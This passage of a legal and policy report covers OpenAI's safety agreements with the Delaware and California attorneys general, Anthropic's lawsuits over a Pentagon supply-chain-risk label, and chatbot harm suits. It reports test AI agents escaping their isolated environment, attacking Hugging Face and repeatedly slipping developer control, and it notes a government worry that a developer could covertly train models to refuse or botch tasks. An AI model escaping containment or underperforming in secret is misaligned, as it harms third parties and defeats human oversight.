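But OpenAI also had reason to keep the nonprofit powerful as a defense against takeovers. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off Musk's bid. The nonprofit's power to choose the business's directors, which became a central condition of the October deal, also protects OpenAI's leaders from a hostile buyer.

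The negotiations lasted until the fall. In September both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths that had "rightly shaken" public confidence in the company, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Bonta's memorandum is dated October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The recapitalization then went ahead.

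### The safety terms

The two documents overlap heavily. Both cover the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra safety measures or halt a release, even if the model's risk is within OpenAI's own thresholds. California also required the nonprofit and the business to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

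The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.

The committee already had these powers under a September 2024 board resolution. The agreements keep the committee inside the nonprofit and require OpenAI to notify California's attorney general before materially changing its authority.

Another term requires directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI had to write this rule into the business's certificate of incorporation. If a rival were about to launch a model and OpenAI's testers asked for another month, the directors could not weigh the lost sales against the risk, although directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

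The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint directors of the business. It holds this power through a special class of shares, Class N, even though it held only 26% of the equity after the recapitalization. Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If all shares count equally and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor (66.7 ÷ 74). That percentage would fall if new share sales diluted the nonprofit's stake.

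Finally, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the business;
- a change to the mission of the business;
- a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, including the right to appoint directors;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice gives Bonta time to ask a judge for an emergency order, but not a veto over the change. He can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review it.

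Smaller terms require OpenAI to publish annual reports on progress toward its mission, meet regularly with the attorney general's office, and continue working to reduce risks to teenagers. None of the terms concerns prices.

### How a state could enforce them

No judge approved either document, so neither is a consent decree. To enforce these agreements, a state would have to file a new lawsuit and prove that OpenAI broke a promise.

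California and OpenAI agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties. A judge could probably still order OpenAI to do what it promised, and punish it for contempt if it refused. Damages are less likely, because the state would struggle to show it had lost money. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that is a party to the memorandum, although many of the promises concern the business. If the business failed to publish its annual report, for example, California would presumably have to sue the nonprofit for not making the business publish it.

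Either attorney general could also sue the nonprofit's directors under charity law for allowing a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, or for keeping on directors of the business who undermine the mission. A Delaware case would probably go to the Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes.

Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI hid something important, he could also argue that he is free to object. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the recapitalization now that OpenAI has taken in so much new investment.

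The public cannot enforce the memorandum, which applies only to its two parties. Shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, but few would bring a suit that could reduce the company's profits. The nonprofit is also a shareholder, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves.

Some breaches would be much easier to prove than others. The examples below are hypothetical.

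| Term | Easy to prove | Hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's power over releases | OpenAI releases a model that the committee has halted | The committee approves everything without looking closely |
| Only the mission counts on safety | Minutes show directors approving a risky release to please investors | Directors say that a fast release serves the mission |
| Nonprofit appoints directors | The business fills a board seat by itself | The nonprofit appoints people who put profit first |
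| Notice to California | OpenAI agrees to a change of control without telling the state | OpenAI decides that a change to the committee's authority is not "material" |

The mission-only rule is the hardest to enforce because a director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that belief can justify almost any release. To prove a violation, a state would need emails or minutes that showed a financial motive.

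The notice term covers a change to the mission but doesn't expressly cover a repeal of the mission-only rule. A repeal would probably violate the memorandum anyway, but California might not hear about it in advance.

### The dispute over their value

Critics objected first to the people in charge. When OpenAI signed the agreements, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. A director who votes on the nonprofit's board to delay a model for the sake of the mission may then have to explain the lost revenue to the business's board. The Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

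Not For Private Gain also objected that the agreements don't fully define "safety and security", that the 2024 resolution setting out the committee's powers isn't public, and that the mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. Its other objection was that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could make it favor speed over caution.

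Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. This probably doesn't breach the memorandum, which protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and doesn't mention the tax form. But requiring directors to consider only the mission does less to protect safety if the mission barely covers it.

Defenders of the agreements usually argue that they created duties that would not otherwise have existed. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which profit could have outweighed safety and the nonprofit would have had no say over releases.

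Before OpenAI's recapitalization, its mission came ahead of profit in every decision, and the nonprofit managed the business directly. The agreements with the Delaware and California attorneys general kept only part of that arrangement. They added specific promises to regulators, along with reports and meetings. An attorney general can now point to a broken promise, which is easier than arguing about whether directors met their general duties.

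### What happened in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, notes that the dates and reasons are not public. The delays weaken Weissman's argument that the nonprofit never acts, but they may not have resulted from the agreements, because the committee had the same power before October 2025.

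The committee's record looks less reassuring after that summer's events. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize that they were its own. On June 27 its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and restarted its cyber tests three days later.

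Not For Private Gain argued that these decisions cast doubt on whether OpenAI was putting the mission first. They may well do so, but a breach would be hard to prove because the mission-only rule binds directors, and the public accounts describe decisions by employees. A state would have to show that the directors knew about the problem or failed to supervise. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but it's not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

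In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, an unreleased model, because it might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The pause looks like the kind of measure the committee can order, but there is no documented link between the committee and the pause. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy and the Hugging Face attack are enough to explain the pause without an order from the committee.

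The agreements are more clearly connected to a change on the board. They gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the deal, says the appointment met the requirement but suggests that OpenAI was also trying to calm the uproar over its safety practices. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

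In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and that they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. No public evidence appears to show that the committee reviewed the dismissals or that either state raised them under the agreements. Neither agreement has a term about firing staff. A state could argue that dismissing safety researchers is a "safety and security" issue, but that argument is hard to assess without a full public definition of the phrase.

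The attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face attack. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware also served a subpoena.

On November 16 California sued both the nonprofit and the business. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.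 If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, the regular meetings promised in the memorandum did not give the state the information it needed.

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum. But the title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, conduct that harms or endangers the community), not its charity law or the memorandum. Under those laws, the state can sue the business directly and ask for civil penalties, and it doesn't have to prove what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

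## Anthropic v. Department of War: may a developer keep limits on military use?

While two states pressed OpenAI to keep its safeguards, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop two. Anthropic's contracts with the department banned the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the company refused to lift those bans, so the government cut it off and labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington, D.C., in September.

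Neither court ordered Anthropic to change its terms or the department to accept them. Everyone in the case agrees that a developer may refuse to sell on the military's terms, and that the military may then buy from someone else. The dispute is about what else the government may do to a developer that refuses.

### The two restrictions

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

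A usage restriction is a contract term that bars customers from using a model in certain ways. Claude Gov had fewer usage restrictions than the commercial version. For example, the department could use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. But the bans on autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance always applied.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and it argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The concern about reliability could fade as models improve. The argument about surveillance law is partly political, and a military customer is less likely to accept it from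 a supplier.

Both bans were written rules that relied on the department to comply. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if someone reported it.

The department did not seem concerned about the restrictions before the dispute. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

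### The refusal

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if the two sides could not agree.

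On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

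Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which would have required a defense contractor to drop Claude even from a customer-service chatbot.

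Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different places. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
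| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a system |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review these decisions |
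| Result | Anthropic won | The department won |

Anthropic (2026) stressed in its D.C. Circuit brief that the statutes were separate sources of authority. The San Francisco case also covered the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which went far beyond either statute.

### The California case

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* blocked the President's ban, Hegseth's ban on business ties and the § 3252 designation. Lin wrote that the department could still stop using Claude and look for a supplier that allowed all lawful uses.

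At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When asked why Hegseth had posted it, the lawyer said, "I don't know." The government still would not agree to an injunction against it.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her main ground was retaliation under the First Amendment, which stops officials from punishing people for protected speech. A company that claims retaliation has to show that:

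- it engaged in protected speech or other protected activity;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing;
- the protected activity was a substantial motive for the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin held that Amodei's public statements about the dispute were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract. Much of the evidence of motive came from Trump and Hegseth themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". In his four-page risk memorandum, Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

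The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin disagreed, noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years and that nobody had documented a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She also thought the continuing negotiations showed that the department could accept Anthropic's position in private and was punishing the company for making it public.

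The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than Lin suggests, because the talks broke down in the same week as Amodei's public statement. Hegseth had also tied his February 24 threat to the contract terms and had not told Anthropic to keep quiet. Michael's memorandum mentioned the press, but it also cited Anthropic's contract demands and its questions about a military operation. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, because the department's concerns about its own systems cannot explain either.

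Anthropic also won on other grounds. Lin found that the government violated due process by acting without notice, when Anthropic could easily have corrected the government's mistakes about how Claude works. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts by adversaries and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained which milder measures he had considered. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic.

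Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps. On the remaining claims, she found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. The department could still end its contracts lawfully.

### The department's national-security case

The department's argument is stronger than the social media posts suggest. A commander who relies on software in an operation needs to know that it will work. Nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do, and testers can check only the situations they think of, so a military that uses one has to trust the company that trains it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a report on the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the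 technology "a fundamental black box".

The department said Anthropic had given it reasons for doubt. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Having to call during combat would be a serious problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

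A company that objected to a lawful mission could obstruct it without a remote switch, by training the next version of the model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. The government argued that Anthropic could do this "preemptively and surreptitiously", whatever the contract said.

The government also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident shows that restrictions meant for the public can get in the way of government work, though nothing suggests malice.

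Canceling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply. This is the best reason for using a designation that reaches subcontractors. However, Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this reason and that ordinary contracting rules also deal with risky subcontractors.

The department's last argument is that Congress and the President should set the limits on surveillance and weapons, because they answer to voters and Anthropic does not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the department.

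The evidence undercuts much of this case. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version, and the department decides when to install it. Michael warned on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but he dropped that claim in a second declaration a week later.

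Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage either. Michael was still pursuing a contract the day after the designation, and in April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Even without that fear, the department could want a supplier whose future models it could trust, and that is a good reason to buy from someone else. The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether it also justifies barring contractors from using Claude.

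### "Manipulate" and "deny"

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case was pending. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. They sided with the military but agreed to hear the case quickly.

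On September 25 the court ruled for the department, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. His reading of the statute turned on two verbs, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the definitions he used. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.) The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

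1. To "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it. The person doing so need not have a bad motive.
2. To "deny" a function is "to decline to grant or allow" it.
3. Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training each new version.
4. Anthropic might use that control to stop Claude from doing things that the department considers lawful and necessary.
5. Claude therefore presents a supply-chain risk, even if Anthropic means well.

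Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not think Anthropic's lack of access to installed models solved the problem, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would eventually need a new version, which Anthropic would train.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

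The text partly supports both judges. "Maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the others. But Katsas's definition of "manipulate" would cover nearly every software company that updates its products, which seems too broad for a law about security threats.

His fourth step is also a prediction. The two bans were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. Katsas allowed the department to infer that a company unwilling to give up a limit in its contract might build one into the model. Henderson objected that this treated a supplier willing to enforce its contract as certain to manipulate its product.

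The law's other requirements matter more as limits on the Secretary when the definition is so broad, but the majority applied them lightly. It let Hegseth make a "clean break" without studying each use of Claude by each contractor. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the department's reasons, responded to them and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

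The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252. The two courts' rulings on motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and relied on Michael's memorandum. He may have wanted to punish Anthropic's speech with the wider bans and would have excluded Claude from military systems anyway. That would fit the D.C. Circuit's decision, but Lin found that speech was a substantial motive for the § 3252 designation too.

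### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments in the petition:

- The majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and the error was not harmless.
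- The Constitution also required notice, and Anthropic received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do.
- Hegseth's own words show that he was retaliating.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that other US companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon declined to comment.

The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it rejects requests to do so.

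The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

### Who could use Claude

Agencies reacted to Trump's order within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the shared AI platform it runs for the government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Treasury and the State Department moved to end their use of it. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

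| From | Civilian agencies | The department | Contractors on defense work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Had to stop | Had to phase Claude out within six months | Had to cut all ties with Anthropic, according to Hegseth |
| March 26 | Could use Claude again | Could keep removing Claude under § 4713 | Could not use Claude under § 4713 |
| August 27 | Could still use Claude, now under a final judgment | No change | No change |
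| September 25 | No change | Could keep removing Claude, with the appeals court's approval | Still could not use Claude |

Practice was looser than the legal position shown in the table. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported in April that the remaining designation kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. But *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a National Review opinion piece from the same month, says the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors continue using the models. News reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was starting to use Mythos around that time.

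The March injunction allowed civilian agencies to return to Claude, and Mythos probably helped make them want to. Anthropic had briefed officials on the model's value for cyber defense and offered national security customers free resources.

Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that the September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. The ruling took no access away from civilian agencies.

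Contractors also had reasons to avoid Anthropic that no injunction could remove. The department has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Lin noted that it could quietly enforce Hegseth's order by passing over companies that kept working with Anthropic. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

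### Revenue, rivals and Anthropic's terms

Before the dispute, Anthropic expected its public-sector business to bring in several hundred million dollars a year in 2026. It told Lin that the government's actions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled in the first days.

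These are the company's own estimates, and they assume all the government's measures stayed in force, including Hegseth's ban on any business with defense contractors. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company. But the § 4713 designation, which her injunction had not suspended, remained in force throughout. Anthropic's growth suggests that this designation alone costs much less than billions, at least while officials enforce it loosely.

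OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Information published an internal memo, attributed to Amodei, that dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, and the court record does not establish what OpenAI agreed to. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January instruction required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. Rivals that signed later therefore presumably accepted it, perhaps with safeguards elsewhere in their agreements.

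Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic does not appear to have changed its position on the two bans. It made its concessions on the other restrictions during the negotiations, before any court ruled, and it still defended the refusal in its October petition.

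### What it costs to keep a safeguard

A court that rules on procurement decides how much the government may take away from a company that keeps a safeguard, not whether the safeguard is wise.

Suppose a developer sells $200 million of AI a year to the department, $300 million to contractors for defense work and $2 billion to the same contractors for other work. (These figures are invented.) The developer refuses to lift a usage restriction.

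| What the government may do | Yearly sales at risk |
|---|---|
| Stop buying from the developer | $200 million |
| Also bar its models from contractors' defense work | $500 million |
| Also make contractors cut all ties with it | $2.5 billion |

Under Hegseth's announcement, keeping its limits on military use would have cost Anthropic $2.5 billion. Lin's rulings removed the ban on all business ties, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the exclusion from defense work, so the cost is now $500 million. It could fall to $200 million if the full court rules for Anthropic. It is unlikely to go lower, because both sides accept that the department may choose its suppliers.

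A large developer may give up $500 million a year to keep its principles or its reputation with employees and other customers, but a small company that sells mainly to defense contractors might not survive losing them. The risk also affects developers that have never argued with the Pentagon. If one of them thinks a new restriction has a 10% chance of leading to a designation, its expected loss from contractors alone is $30 million a year (10% of $300 million). It may then leave the restriction out, and no court would review that decision.

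Ordinary customers probably won't pay more as a result, because losing a buyer does not raise the cost of serving the others.

How much the safeguard achieves depends on other developers. If the department can get a similar model without the restriction, the developer has kept its own model out of autonomous weapons or mass surveillance but has not prevented either. It has more influence if its rivals insist on the same limit, or if its model can do something that theirs cannot. Officials' interest in Mythos, only weeks after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, suggests that a good enough model can reduce how much business a developer loses by keeping a limit.

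## Suits by users and families over harm from chatbots

Families and users have sued chatbot companies, alleging that they set too few limits on their products. The two leading cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, each concern a teenager who died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. The parties in *Garcia* settled, and the court in *Raine* has not ruled on who was at fault. Both companies have changed what minors can do with their products, and Character.AI no longer offers minors open-ended chat. No judge ordered those changes, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to them.

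### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters, some based on celebrities or fictional people. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized his mother's account, which it had to assume was true when deciding whether to dismiss her case. According to her, Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the characters.

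His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model and rehired both men.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally caused emotional distress, Futurism reported. Google stayed in the case, partly as the alleged maker of a component of the product (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). A large company that supplies a startup with technology may therefore have to defend the startup's product in court too.

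The ruling allowed the case to move to discovery and perhaps a jury trial, without finding that anyone had done wrong. The defendants asked to appeal the legal questions immediately, and Conway refused. The two sides settled in January 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not yet reached the merits. A Colorado family suing the company reached an agreement in principle with it the same week. The terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company promised any safeguards.

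### Negligence, defective design and failure to warn

Plaintiffs in these cases use old legal theories that courts developed for things like cars and medicines.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | Example in a chatbot case | Change that would lower the company's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take care, failed to, and so caused harm | It released a model without testing how it treats people in crisis | More testing and human review |
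| Defective design | The design was unsafe and caused harm, even if the company was careful | The chatbot imitates affection and never ends a conversation | Age checks, fewer human mannerisms |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users | Parents did not know that a child could become dependent on the app | Warnings and alerts to parents |

People usually have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have custody of the person, as a hospital might. Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had custody of her son. Conway relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risk, partly because Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words.

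Design claims raise a different problem, because strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) covers only products. These are typically objects such as cars and water heaters, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. Parents who sued over killings they blamed on violent video games lost on this point.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She cited a Florida case in which the court treated Lyft's app as a product after it had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash. The alleged defects in Character.AI included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed to stutter and say "uhm".

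This distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character says. It works less well for mannerisms, since a stutter in a text message is both a design choice and part of the message. Conway added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The same is true of almost any harmful sentence a model writes, so a court that took this reasoning far enough would leave no "ideas or expressions" protected. Because the case settled, nobody had to decide how to separate design from expression.

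The suits against OpenAI rely on the same theories. The Raine family argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Other plaintiffs object to its persistent memory, human-like empathy, round-the-clock availability and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree). Many customers like some of these features, so a jury would have to decide, for example, whether a memory that helps most people is a defect because it makes a few more dependent.

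### The free-speech and Section 230 defenses

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters write. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway said it had not explained how they were alike. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that it was unclear whether anyone has chosen to express what a language model produces. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

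Critics thought the ruling was plainly wrong. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, called it unfortunate. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman guessed that defense lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, responds that chatbot outputs lack the human intention that expression requires.

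I think the critics are probably right that much chatbot output deserves some protection as speech, because readers have an interest in receiving information whatever produced it. That protection would not end the lawsuits, because courts already hold people liable for some speech, such as defamation, and a missing age check is not speech.

Whether AI companies are liable for harm from their chatbots is still an open question. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has argued to the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI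 In Shooting Suit* reports.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields social media companies from liability for the comments, pictures and videos that users post. Chatbot developers have trouble using this defense because their own models write the text. The defendants in Garcia relied mainly on other arguments.

Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over features instead of content. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively accepted that approach in the state's case against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). A developer might still have a Section 230 defense when its model merely repeats text from another website. Otherwise, the law probably protects chatbots much less than it protects social networks.

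### Raine v. OpenAI

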